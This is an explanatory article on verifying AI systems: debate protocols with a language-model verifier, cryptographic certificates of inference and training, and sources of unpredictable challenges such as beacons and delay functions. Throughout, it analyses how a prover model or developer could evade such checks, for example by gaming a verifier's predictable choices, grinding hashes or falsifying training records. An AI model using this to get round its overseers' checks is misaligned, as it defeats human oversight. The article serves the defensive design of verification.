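*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) replaces the person with a second language model. The prover gives an answer and supports it with three to five smaller claims. The verifier accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges the claim it finds least convincing. Because it doesn't pick that claim at random, the protocol has no known probability of catching an error. Sedoc and colleagues say that the formal guarantees of interactive proofs don't carry over.

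The experiments measured how often an answer was correct when the prover had not changed it and the verifier accepted it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was the verifier. With this pair, 77% of answers met both conditions, and 84.2% of those were correct, about 30 percentage points more than among the rest. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, only 43% of answers met both conditions, but 97.6% of those were correct.

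On Humanity's Last Exam, a broader and harder set of expert questions, some weaker pairs of prover and verifier accepted answers that were no more accurate than the ones they rejected, or were less accurate. Sedoc and colleagues attribute this to a verifier that lacked the knowledge to judge the arguments. Zhang and colleagues later instructed provers to defend wrong answers, and the verifier rejected most of the provers' arguments. Those results apply to the models and instructions tested, and provide little evidence about a prover that has learned which arguments this verifier tends to accept.

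### Why a recording is less convincing

A recording of a successful conversation gives a third party less assurance than the live exchange gave the questioner, because the third party has to trust that the prover didn't know the questions in advance. The forged Chaum–Pedersen conversation from earlier, which began with a known challenge, would look as valid as a live one when recorded. For zero-knowledge protocols, this weakness follows from the definition Hammond and Adam-Day use, which requires that a simulator can produce almost the same conversations without the prover.

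Recordings remain useful when the reader can repeat the decisive check. Anyone can verify the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 from the stored proof, because that check uses no randomness. In Chen and colleagues' protocol, a reader could pick new random positions in the committed list, but the prover would have to be available to reveal the entries there. After a debate, a reader who doesn't trust B could ask another model to search A's written steps for an error.

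### Could a hash choose the questions?

The theorems above cover only live conversations, so none applies when a hash supplies the questions. Some of the protocols would be easier to convert than others.

Hashing alone can't turn a debate into a single message from A, because B has to read A's steps and find the mistake. A step picked at random by a hash would almost always be correct. The random numbers in the stochastic protocol could come from a hash, but A could then try slightly different stated probabilities until the hash gave favorable numbers. The debate theorem doesn't cover that attack.

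The protocol of Chen and colleagues looks like a better candidate. The prover could hash its commitment to choose which places in the list to check, and Micali's SNARG already does something similar for Kilian's system. But a soundness error of 0.7% would be far too large, because a cheating prover would need only about 150 attempts on average to find a commitment whose hash avoided all its false answers. To reduce the error to 2⁻¹²⁸, the verifier would have to check about 8,800 human judgements instead of 500. This might still be worthwhile for a computation with a million judgements, but the protocol is meant to save human attention.

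Even then, a computer couldn't check the result alone, as it could an ordinary certificate, because someone would still have to ask people the selected questions or trust a record of their answers.

### Is a fallible verifier the bigger problem?

One objection to worrying about predictable coins is that the verifier's own mistakes matter more. Choosing the question at random doesn't help a verifier that can't recognise a wrong answer. The failures on Humanity's Last Exam support this view, since they happened without any prover learning the questions in advance.

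Many of the guarantees also don't cover whether people are right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgement as the standard of correctness, but acknowledge that it "is fallible in many ways". They leave open whether debate can work when the verifier gets some questions wrong. Chen and colleagues define a form of robustness that limits the damage from a few mistakes, and suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer. Neither measure helps if most people share the same misconception.

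Still, unpredictable questions make a moderately reliable verifier much more useful. Suppose a prover commits to a list of statements, half of them false, and the verifier notices 90% of the false statements it examines. If the verifier's mistakes are independent, the chance that 20 random checks all pass is less than 1 in 100,000. But if the prover knows in advance which 20 statements the verifier will examine, it can make those true and pass every time, even against a verifier that never makes a mistake.

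This reply depends on the verifier's mistakes being scattered. If a prover knows what kind of error the verifier overlooks, it can make only errors of that kind, and the verifier will keep approving false statements even when they are selected at random. Zhang and colleagues include the verifier's mistakes in their bound, but the bound needs a limit on how often those mistakes happen that holds for every prover. Their simulations used a language model as the verifier, so they don't provide that limit for human verifiers.

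## Which certificates about a model's computation or training depend on the challenge?

People often can't judge a model's argument, but a program can check certificates about the model's computation without human judgement, because that computation is arithmetic. Such a certificate might claim that a stated model produced a reply, or that a training run followed its declared recipe. The prover is usually the company that runs the model. Some of these certificates are worthless if the prover can foresee the challenge. Others need no challenge but require the user to have data that the prover hasn't seen.

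### Proving which model replied

A customer who sends a prompt to a hosted model receives only text. The company could have used a cheaper model, rounded the weights more coarsely than advertised, or cut the reply short. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that rules out all three for models with public weights. Its certificate shows that a committed model, given the prompt and random seed, produces exactly these tokens and stops where it should.

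Sable certifies a version of the model that Solberg has converted to use only whole numbers. The conversion is needed because language models normally compute with floating-point numbers, and the results vary slightly with the software and with how the server groups requests. One changed rounding can alter every later word. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text collection.

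*VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) certifies the scores of reward models, which rate language models' answers. Developers use these scores in training, and a marketplace might use them to decide what to pay workers. The certificate shows that a registered reward model computed the score with declared numerical settings. In tests, the certified version preferred the same answer as the original in 93.5% to 99% of comparisons.

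| System | Model | Input length | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 tokens | 85 seconds | 20 seconds |
| VRMaaS | 1B reward model | 256 tokens | 50 seconds | 2 to 3 seconds |
| VRMaaS | 8B reward model | 512 tokens | 206 seconds | 4 to 5 seconds |

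Each system needs one graphics card to prove a claim, though the teams used different cards. For 4,096 tokens on Qwen2.5-32B, Sable takes about 50 times as long to prove the computation as to run it, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Sable's certificate is about 135 MiB, which suits an auditor better than an ordinary customer. Anthropic's provable inference system has certificates of about 18.8 MB and keeps the weights secret. But according to Solberg, Anthropic's system doesn't check how the model sampled its words, and it would accept a truncated reply as a complete, shorter one.

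### Where the challenges come in

For a 4,096-token certificate, Sable's prover commits to more than 100 billion numbers, including the weights and intermediate results. Challenges then test whether these numbers are consistent with each other. Sumcheck verifies the matrix multiplications. For functions such as exponentials, the prover shows that each input and its output appear together in a public table.

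A simplified example with single values shows why the table check needs an unpredictable challenge. The prover states how many times it used each table value. The protocol then draws a random number Z and compares two totals. The first adds 1/(Z − a) for every value a that the prover used, and the second adds m/(Z − v) for every table value v, where m is the stated count for v. If the prover is honest, the totals agree for every Z.

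Suppose arithmetic is modulo 11, and the prover used the value 5 once, although the table contains 1 and not 5. The prover claims that it used the value 1 three times. If Z = 7, the totals 1/(7 − 5) and 3/(7 − 1) both equal 1/2, so the check passes. No other Z would let this false count pass. A prover that knew Z in advance could work out a false count that passes for almost any Z, so Sable's prover has to commit to the counts before the hash produces Z.

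The last challenge picks 153 random places in an encoded version of the committed numbers, and the prover reveals the values there. A cheating prover that can't foresee the places escapes detection with probability about 2⁻⁷³, which is too high when it can grind. Solberg therefore adds a "proof of work", which requires the prover to compute about a billion hashes before it learns the places. With this work included, each hash gives a cheating prover at most about a 2⁻¹⁰³ chance of success. A prover that computed 2⁸⁰ hashes would succeed with probability about 1 in 11 million.

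One certificate uses about 500,000 challenges, which is so many that the general bound for the Fiat–Shamir transform would be useless. Solberg instead relies on round-by-round soundness, which limits the chance that any single challenge lets a false claim pass. Solberg acknowledges that one step of the analysis, about combining data of different lengths, doesn't follow directly from a published theorem, but argues that the step has a wide margin.

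VRMaaS combines many matrix multiplications into one check by giving each a random weight and adding them up. To avoid the flaw in Linea's combined check, the prover gets the weights by hashing an ordered list of the operations together with its commitments to the data.

#### Randomness in the reply itself

Sable also needs a random number that isn't a challenge. Language models often choose among likely words at random, and a server that picked the random seed could generate many replies, each with a valid certificate, and send the one it preferred. So the customer supplies the random number, and the server must hash it with the prompt and other public values to get the seed.

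The server can still refuse to answer until a customer's number gives a reply that suits it. Solberg suggests that customers count refusals, or send the number only once the server is committed to answering. If the model always picks the most likely word, the customer's number has no effect, and the server can safely reuse an old certificate for the same prompt.

### What the two systems assume about the hash

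Both soundness proofs model the hash as a random oracle. Sable uses the core of BLAKE3, a standard hash function, in a mode that Solberg designed. Its commitments also require that nobody can find two inputs with the same BLAKE3 hash. VRMaaS uses Poseidon2, a successor to Poseidon. Its commitments, like those of Bulletproofs, are secure only if discrete logarithms on an elliptic curve are hard to compute. Liao and colleagues calculate that their algebraic checks fail with probability below 2⁻²²⁰, but warn that the whole system is less secure than that because it also depends on the curve and the hash.

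*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), which certifies ordinary floating-point inference, goes further in checking the mathematics, with Lean proofs covering its round-by-round soundness. These proofs apply to the interactive protocol, so they don't show that any particular hash function is a safe source of challenges.

#### Can the prover choose the program?

The known general attacks on hashed challenges require the prover to design a program around the hash, or data that a circuit runs as a program. Sable gives the server no chance to do this when the weights are public. A registry publishes a commitment to the weights and a digest of every other constant, and anyone can recompute both. Solberg insists that the server must never supply the commitment or the digest.

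Sable is meant only for models with public weights, because Solberg identifies two problems with using it when the weights are secret. The company being checked would then choose the weights and compute the commitment, and weights outside the permitted range would invalidate the soundness proof. Solberg hasn't yet built the one-time check that would exclude them. Each certificate's random challenges also reveal new parts of the encoded weights, so a customer could reconstruct the whole model from about 19,000 certificates.

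In VRMaaS, a dishonest provider may choose any private inputs and submit proofs of any operations, but the auditor should accept only the operations that follow from the registered model, in the declared order. The provider therefore can't get its own program accepted, as long as someone trustworthy registered the model, the settings and the verification software.

Solberg plans to shrink Sable's certificates by proving, in a second certificate, that the verifier accepted the first. The program for the second certificate would have to compute the hash function, BLAKE3. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) already uses recursive proofs, together with the Fiat–Shamir transform, to certify a version of a DeepSeek model. If the designers fix the program in advance, the prover still can't plant an attack in it, but the random oracle model gives no assurance about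 recursive proofs.

#### A valid certificate for the wrong request

Unpredictable challenges don't stop a provider from presenting a true certificate in the wrong context. Liao and colleagues tested this on two small models with an ordinary proof of inference. The proof still passed when they changed the request it supposedly answered, the model commitment or the numerical settings, or when they replayed an old result. VRMaaS makes these details part of what the auditor checks. It rejected all 13 attacks in tests on each of its 1B, 3B and 8B reward models.

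The proof starts after the request's text is converted into a list of numbers, and it doesn't show that the numbers came from that text. The auditor can therefore confirm which request the certificate is for, but not that the model scored that request's text.

### Certifying that a model learned well

A certificate can also claim that a learned rule, or hypothesis, is nearly as accurate as the best one in some class. A user can estimate the rule's error from a modest number of examples, but it is harder to tell whether another rule in the class would do much better.

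In 2021, Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff proposed interactive proofs for this problem, called PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal with an approximation factor α and a tolerance ε. If the best rule in the class has error b, the verifier should accept only rules with error at most α × b + ε, except with small probability. For example, if α = 1, ε = 2% and the best rule is wrong 10% of the time, an accepted rule should be wrong at most 12% of the time. This must hold even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

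One of the original protocols, like Chung and colleagues' delegation scheme, relies on questions whose purpose the prover can't recognise. The verifier has only randomly chosen labelled examples, but it wants to run a learning algorithm that needs labels for points the algorithm chooses. It asks the prover for those labels and mixes in some points whose labels it already knows. If the verifier includes 50 known points and the prover gives false labels for 10% of all the points, the verifier catches it with probability above 99%.

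Interaction can greatly reduce the number of examples the verifier needs. Gur and colleagues give a protocol for rules that depend on only k of n inputs. The number of examples grows with 2ᵏ but doesn't depend on n, so verifying a rule based on five inputs takes no more examples when there are a million inputs than when there are a hundred.

They also show that if the honest prover is allowed unlimited computing power, a constant number of labelled examples is enough for any class of yes-or-no rules. Such a protocol is impractical, because no honest company could do the computation required of the prover.

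### The user's own data as the test

Live protocols require the company to answer each user separately. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) shows how a company can publish one certificate that every user checks against their own data. The method covers algorithms that learn from averages over the data, such as the share of records that satisfy some condition, and the choice of each average may depend on the earlier results. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, can take this form.

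If the algorithm makes no random choices, the certificate is the list of answers. The user runs the same algorithm but takes each answer from the certificate, which produces the full list of questions. The user then estimates all the averages from their own sample and rejects the certificate if any answer is too far from its estimate.

Suppose the algorithm works whenever every answer is within 3 percentage points of the truth. The user accepts an answer if it is within 2 points of their own estimate. If that estimate is accurate to within 1 point, every accepted answer is within 3 points of the truth, so the learned rule is valid for the user's data. This holds even if the company trained on a very different population. A hospital could therefore check a published model against its own patients' records.

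Checking takes less data than learning, but the user still has to run the whole algorithm. Learning with k questions that depend on earlier answers requires a number of records that grows roughly with √k. For checking, the number grows only with log k, because the user already has all the questions. By a standard bound, about 61,000 records are enough to estimate 1,000 averages to within 1 percentage point with 99% confidence, and about 96,000 are enough for a million averages.

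This certificate has no challenge, but the user's sample must be independent of it, because the bound assumes that the questions don't depend on which records the user drew. If the company knew the sample, it could adjust its answers within the permitted error to steer the algorithm towards questions on which that sample is misleading. Publishing one sample for everyone to use would let the company do this, so the bound would no longer be guaranteed.

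#### Algorithms that make random choices

If the learning algorithm starts from a random point, a dishonest company could pick a starting point that makes it fail. Ngo and Kim use the Fiat–Shamir transform, so a hash supplies the random choices, and they prove soundness in the random oracle model. The algorithm is fixed, so the company can't substitute its own program.

The guarantee weakens as the algorithm uses fresh randomness more often. Ngo and Kim divide a run into "epochs", each of which begins with a new random string and makes no further random choices. After the first epoch, the company can vary its earlier answers slightly and hash again until it gets a string it likes. If one string in 1,000 makes the algorithm fail, the company needs about 1,000 attempts to find one. The loss in soundness grows exponentially with the number of epochs, so the theorem covers only algorithms with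 a fixed number of them.

A training run that makes all its random choices at the start has one epoch. A run that draws a new random batch of data at each step may have as many epochs as steps, and the theorem gives it no useful guarantee. The company sees the algorithm's random choices, so the algorithm must also work when whoever answers its queries knows them.

### Re-running parts of a training run

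Proving every step of a large training run would take a very large amount of computation. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for governments to check, with less computation, that developers follow agreed rules, such as limits on the computing power or data used in training. The proposal builds on "proof-of-learning", which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 as a way to prove ownership of a model. Later work found proof-of-learning insecure.

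The check has four steps:

1. The developer records a transcript of the run, including its settings, the order of its training data and regular copies of the weights, called checkpoints.
2. The developer gives the verifier hashes of the transcript, which act as a commitment.
3. The verifier chooses some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints.
4. On computers that both sides trust, they repeat the training between each pair and compare the result with the recorded checkpoint.

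Suppose a transcript has 10,000 segments and 500 of them are false. If the verifier repeats 100 segments chosen at random, which takes only 1% of the original computation, it misses all the false ones about 0.6% of the time. But if only ten segments are false, it misses them all about 90% of the time. Checking random segments is therefore useful only against a developer that must falsify a large part of the record.

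The verifier must choose the segments after the developer has committed to the transcript. A developer that knew beforehand which 100 segments would be checked could record those truthfully and falsify the other 9,900.

A hash of the commitment could determine which segments the verifier repeats, but an error of 0.6% would be far too large to withstand grinding. To reduce the error to 2⁻¹²⁸, the verifier would have to repeat about 1,600 segments, or 16% of the run. Shavit notes that developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%. Choosing the segments at random live, or with a public randomness beacon, avoids the extra work.

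These figures assume that a false segment always fails when the verifier repeats it. But small hardware differences keep even an honest repetition from matching exactly, so the verifier has to allow some error. When Shavit wrote, nobody had proved how hard it is to forge a transcript within that allowance, and he left a provably secure method as an open problem. The developer may also be willing to spend more on a forgery than the original run cost.

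Shavit also suggests that the developer could commit to its settings and data before training starts, when it can't yet know what weights the run will produce. Another suggestion is that verifiers could keep some of their tests secret, as international nuclear inspectors do, so the developer would have to commit to a transcript without knowing how they will examine it.

#### Finding the training runs

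A transcript is no use if the developer hides the run. Shavit proposes that AI chips record a hash of the weights in their memory at random times, and that inspectors examine randomly chosen chips. The times must be unpredictable so that the developer can't replace the weights just before a recording.

Suppose a developer with 1,000 chips uses ten of them for a year, which is about what training GPT-3 would take on Nvidia H100 chips. An inspector who picks a chip at random has a 1% chance of choosing one of the ten. If each chip makes a recording every ten days on average, the chance that it made at least one in the past month is 95%. Each inspection therefore finds evidence with probability q = 0.0095, and n inspections find it with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Shavit calculates that 243 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching the run. If the developer had 100,000 chips, the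 same chance would require about 24,300 inspections a year.

### What a correct computation leaves out

A sound system will certify a misaligned model's harmful or deceptive reply if the model computed it correctly. Liao and colleagues note that their certificate for reward models shows that the registered model produced the score, not that the model is unbiased, well trained or aligned. A developer could therefore train on bad scores even if every score is certified.

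Certificates about training have a similar limit. A transcript can show how much computing power and which data a developer used, but Shavit notes that nobody can yet reliably predict a model's abilities from this. The verifier can also test the finished weights, and the transcript helps establish that they are the right weights to test.

Ngo and Kim's certificates cover how well a rule works, but only on average over the user's data. A rule can be right for 99.9% of a hospital's patients and still fail for every patient with a particular rare condition.

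## How can a verifier get a challenge the prover could not foresee?

When a verifier spot-checks a training transcript by repeating some of its segments, the developer must not know in advance which ones. The verifier can draw the challenge itself after the developer commits to the transcript, take it from a public source, or produce it jointly with other people. Certificates that involve no challenge, such as Lean proofs, don't need this precaution.

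### Drawing coins after the prover commits

In a live exchange, the verifier picks its random challenge only after receiving the prover's commitment, so the prover can't try many commitments offline until one yields a challenge it can answer. No program that the prover wrote earlier can compute the challenge, so the attacks of Khovratovich and colleagues fail. Fenzi's attack also fails, even without his repair. The verifier has to trust only its own random number generator.

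The drawback is that a record of the exchange may not convince anyone else. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) points out that a corrupt auditor could pick convenient items and claim to have picked them at random.

The generator's output must also be hard to predict. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes a case where random-looking numbers came from a weak source. Some widely used cryptographic standards rest on 160-bit "seeds" whose origin was unknown until October 2026, when a team at Anthropic found that someone had produced them with an ordinary generator, drand48, started from the computer's clock in 1997 or 1998. This did no harm, because the seeds were always meant to be public. But if a verifier drew a 160-bit challenge this way, a prover that knew only the day would have just 86,400 starting values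 to try, one for each second.

### When the verifier is a language model

Several proposals for questioning an AI use a second language model as the verifier. If that model also picks the questions that are meant to be random, its choices may be easy to predict.

In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked 18 families of open-weight models for a random whole number between 1 and N. Ansari computed the probability that each model assigns to each number directly, rather than estimating it from samples. The main measure is the share of probability that would have to move to other numbers to make the choice perfectly even. In all 15 families that allowed a comparison, the version trained to follow instructions chose less evenly than the original.

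In one of the worst cases, with numbers up to 30, this training raised the measure for Google's gemma-3-4b from 0.135 to 0.966, almost the maximum. When its reply had to begin with "Answer:", the trained model chose 17 with a probability that rounds to 1.000. If this model were picking which of 30 statements to check, a prover could make the 17th true and the other 29 false.

Most models are less extreme, but they still avoid some numbers. The trained versions almost never chose 1 or N, and they chose multiples of 10 at most 12% as often as a uniform random choice would. In a list of 100 entries, a verifier like this would hardly ever check entries 1, 10, 20, ..., 100. The favourite number varies between models, so a prover would need to know which model it faced to predict it.

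Many of the models Ansari tested are small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer. But an earlier study, *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025), found that large models such as GPT and Gemini were at least as biased as smaller ones. The bias also doesn't come mainly from the software that samples the model's words. Ansari found that a common sampling setting added only 0.035 to the measure in the median case.

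The verifier should draw its coins outside the model. Ansari ran a cryptographic generator through the same analysis, and after 200,000 draws its measure was 0.004, about what chance alone would produce. The program that draws the number should also pass it straight to the protocol. If the model could reject a number and request another, its choices would bias the challenge again.

### Taking the challenge from a public beacon

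A randomness beacon publishes random numbers, called pulses, at regular times. Michael Rabin proposed the idea in 1983 and imagined a satellite broadcasting signed numbers to Earth. A beacon lets people who were not present check how the challenge arose. The procedure that Kelsey and colleagues recommend, applied to a training transcript, would run as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to its transcript. A public statement names the beacon, the exact time of a future pulse, and the program that will turn the pulse into a list of segments.
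2. When the pulse appears, anyone can hash it together with the hash of the statement to get a seed.
3. The program turns the seed into the list, and the verifier repeats those segments.

The program must make no random choices of its own. The statement should also say what happens if the beacon fails at the chosen time. Otherwise, the developer could use an outage as an excuse to draw again. If nobody can publish the statement in advance, Kelsey and colleagues recommend using the noon pulse by default, so that no one can try many pulses and report the most convenient one.

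A pulse stamped noon shows that the challenge was not public before noon, but it doesn't show that the commitment already existed by then. Outsiders need separate evidence that it did, such as a public log entry with a date they trust.

Protocols with several rounds need a new pulse for each challenge, and the prover must publish its next message before that pulse appears. A sumcheck with 30 variables would take about half an hour with one pulse a minute. Deriving all 30 challenges from a single pulse would be faster, but the prover could then search offline for messages that let it cheat in the later rounds.

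#### The NIST beacon

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a "pulse" containing 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each pulse also includes a timestamp, a signature and a hash of the previous pulse, so even NIST can't change an old pulse undetected while other people hold copies of later ones. Shortcuts in the chain let a reader confirm the link between two pulses 50 years apart by checking fewer than 200 others.

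These checks show that the record is consistent, but they don't show that the numbers were unpredictable. Kelsey and colleagues warn that compromised beacon software could compute pulses early and leak them. NIST can limit this by including outside information in a pulse, which shows that the beacon did not compute the pulse before that information became available.

An insider could also bias a pulse by producing many candidates and publishing the best. Kelsey and colleagues give the example of a device that makes about 2²⁰ signatures a minute, enough to force 20 bits of the output. An insider who computed a day's pulses in advance would have time to force about ten more bits. Forcing about 30 bits to help the prover could raise a protocol's chance of a false acceptance from 2⁻⁴⁰ to about 1 in 1,000.

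#### drand

drand spreads the trust over several organisations, which call themselves the League of Entropy. Bonneau (2025), in *Randomness beacons in theory and practice*, reports that it had 20 computers, or nodes, run by universities and companies. Each node holds a share of a secret signing key that no single node knows. Any 11 nodes can together sign the number of the current round, and the output comes from that signature. The original network does this every 30 seconds, while a newer one that drand (2023) announced takes 3 seconds.

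Only one valid signature exists for each round, so the nodes can't choose among several outputs. Anyone can check the signature with the group's public key. According to drand's *Security Model*, attackers who controlled 11 nodes couldn't change any output, but they could compute every future one. A challenge drawn from those outputs would then be foreseeable, and the published record would show no trace of the attack.

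The nodes also share software, so one bug can undermine them all. McClurg (2025), in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*, describes a flaw that let one operator issue certain commands in the name of the others from June 2024 until February 2025. A rogue operator could have removed the other nodes step by step and recovered the whole key. The developers released a fix the day after receiving the report. McClurg says that an attack would have been obvious to many people and that none took place on any major installation.

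drand's unpredictability is also computational. Its signatures use an elliptic curve, and a prover that could compute discrete logarithms on this curve could derive the secret key from the public one. If the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December extend to such curves, drand would be a poor source of challenges for an AI that knows about them.

#### CURBy

The Colorado University Randomness Beacon (CURBy) was running by November 2024 and offers evidence that its raw numbers did not exist in advance. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes the Bell test it relies on, an experiment with pairs of entangled photons. Two stations 110 metres apart each receive one photon of a pair and choose at random between two ways of measuring it. Each station records its result before a signal travelling at the speed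 of light could bring it the other station's choice. Over many pairs, the results match more closely than they could if fixed beforehand.

Three organisations share the work:

1. The University of Colorado publishes the settings for its analysis.
2. NIST runs 15 million trials in about a minute and publishes a hash of the data.
3. The university checks that the data are unpredictable enough and commits to using the next drand output.
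4. It uses that output to condense the data into 512 nearly uniform bits.

Each organisation's record includes hashes from the others' records, so changing an old entry unnoticed would mean rewriting every organisation's record. Peter Brown, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), says undetected manipulation would require tampering with measurements and hash chains at several sites at once.

Users don't have to trust a description of how the photon source works, but they do have to assume that the stations measure time and distance accurately, that the stations choose their settings independently of the equipment, and that nobody tampers with the recording devices. People with access to the photon data could compute the result as soon as drand's output appears, minutes before CURBy publishes it, so the prover should have to commit before drand's output appears.

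In its first 40 days, CURBy succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, and most pulses took between 207 and 328 seconds. The equipment must stop for about seven hours each day. The guarantee allows an error of 2⁻⁶⁴, which the verifier must add to the protocol's own soundness error.

### One commitment per pulse

A beacon doesn't stop a prover from making many commitments before a pulse and later showing only one that passes. This is grinding again, except that the prover has to make all its attempts before it sees the pulse. As with a hash, M attempts raise the chance of success to at most M × ε, where ε is the protocol's soundness error. In the earlier example of training transcripts, a false record passed 0.6% of the time, so a developer that committed to 1,000 such records would expect about six to pass.

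Suppose instead that each party may make only one commitment per pulse. A party's chance of getting any false claim accepted over N pulses is then at most N × ε, and the chance that at least one of P parties does so is at most P × N × ε. A beacon that pulses every minute produces 525,600 pulses a year. If ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, one party's chance of success in a year is at most about 1 in 2 million, and the chance that any of 1,000 parties succeeds is at most about 1 in 2,100.

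The limit works only if the verifier enforces it strictly. One company must not be able to register under many names. A single short hash can also commit to a list of a million transcripts, so the rules must require each commitment to cover exactly one transcript. The verifier should count it as a failure if the prover fails to respond after seeing the pulse.

### Making randomness jointly

People who don't trust any beacon can produce the challenge together. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each announce a number from 0 to 10 and use the sum, modulo 11, as the challenge. Once Alice has announced 4 and Bob has announced 9, Carol can choose the result. To get 7, for example, she announces 5.

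The usual repair is for all three to commit to their numbers before anyone reveals one. Carol can no longer choose her number after seeing the others, but she can still refuse to reveal it. If she committed to 5, the result is 7 if she reveals it and 2 if the group leaves her out. Picking the result she prefers can up to double her chance of getting a convenient challenge. If k participants collude and reveal last, they can choose among up to 2ᵏ results. Starting again whenever someone refuses doesn't help, because it gives whoever refused another draw.

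Withholding is also a problem when a user combines two beacons. In the scheme of Kelsey and colleagues, each pulse commits the beacon to a number that it reveals in the next pulse, and the user hashes the two beacons' outputs together. Neither beacon can choose its number after seeing the other's, so one honest beacon is enough to prevent that kind of bias. But if a beacon withholds its number, the user has to abandon the attempt.

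In 1986 Richard Cleve proved that no ordinary protocol can solve this problem completely without an honest majority. In any two-party protocol with r rounds, one side can bias a coin toss by roughly 1/r or more. Some systems fine participants who don't reveal their numbers. The Ethereum blockchain penalises withholding in its own beacon, but Bonneau cites research showing that withholding can still be profitable. Other systems let a majority reconstruct any missing number, but a dishonest majority could then learn every number early.

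#### Verifiable delay functions

A delay function takes a long time to compute even with many processors, because each step needs the result of the one before. In *Verifiable Delay Functions*, Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues (2018) require a "verifiable" delay function to have a unique output that anyone can check quickly.

A common way to build a delay function is repeated squaring. Starting from 5 and working modulo 77, the results are 25, 9, 4 and 16. Real systems use enormous numbers and may take many millions of steps. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can skip most of the steps, so the delay is reliable only if nobody knows the factors. The Chia blockchain, which has used a delay function since 2021, squares elements of a different mathematical structure that doesn't require anyone to generate secret factors.

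The Unicorn protocol, which Arjen Lenstra and Benjamin Wesolowski introduced in 2015, uses a delay function to stop the last participant from steering the challenge. Everyone posts a number before a deadline. The group then hashes all the numbers together, runs the result through the delay function, and uses the output as the challenge. If the posting window lasts one minute and the function takes an hour, Carol, posting last, can see everyone else's numbers but can't work out before the deadline what challenge her own number would produce. She also can't withhold anything afterward, because the protocol has no later reveal step.

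One honest participant is enough, even if all the others collude. Cleve's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that a cheater can compute the protocol's result as quickly as it needs to. *Good things come to those who wait* (Bonneau, Bünz and colleagues) proves that any protocol that beats Cleve's limit contains a delay function in some form. It also shows that, in the random oracle model, a weak kind of delay function is enough to build a beacon.

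This method requires someone to do the slow computation and everyone else to wait for it. In the example above, a participant with hardware 60 times faster than expected could finish before the deadline and choose its number accordingly. Bonneau also notes that current designs rely on relatively new assumptions. An AI that found a shortcut for the computation would have the same advantage as one with faster hardware.

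### Choosing a source

| Source of the challenge | Who or what the verifier must trust | Delay per challenge | Can outsiders check? | Does unpredictability rest on a computational assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live coins | Its own generator | Almost none | No | No, if the generator uses physical randomness |
| NIST beacon | NIST's staff and equipment | Up to 1 minute | The record, but not that the pulse was secret | Partly: it hashes physical randomness |
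| drand | At most 10 of 20 nodes are corrupt | 3 or 30 seconds | The record, but not that the output was secret | Yes |
| CURBy | The Bell test's timing, settings and recording | About 3.5 to 5.5 minutes, with a daily break | Yes, including the evidence of randomness | Not for the photon data, but the drand seed does |
| Joint numbers with a delay function | One honest participant | The posting window plus the computation | Yes, if they trust one participant | Yes |
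| Hash of the conversation | Nobody | None | Yes | Yes |

Outsiders who rely on any of the public sources also need trustworthy evidence of when the prover made its commitment. A protocol that is sound against provers with unlimited computing power when run live loses that guarantee if its challenges come from drand or a delay function.

A verifier that wants to convince both itself and others can take part in the joint protocol and post its own number only after the prover has committed. The verifier then knows that at least one participant was honest, and it has to assume only that the others can't speed up the delay function. Outsiders can recompute the challenge from the published numbers, but they still have to trust that at least one participant didn't share its number with the prover beforehand.
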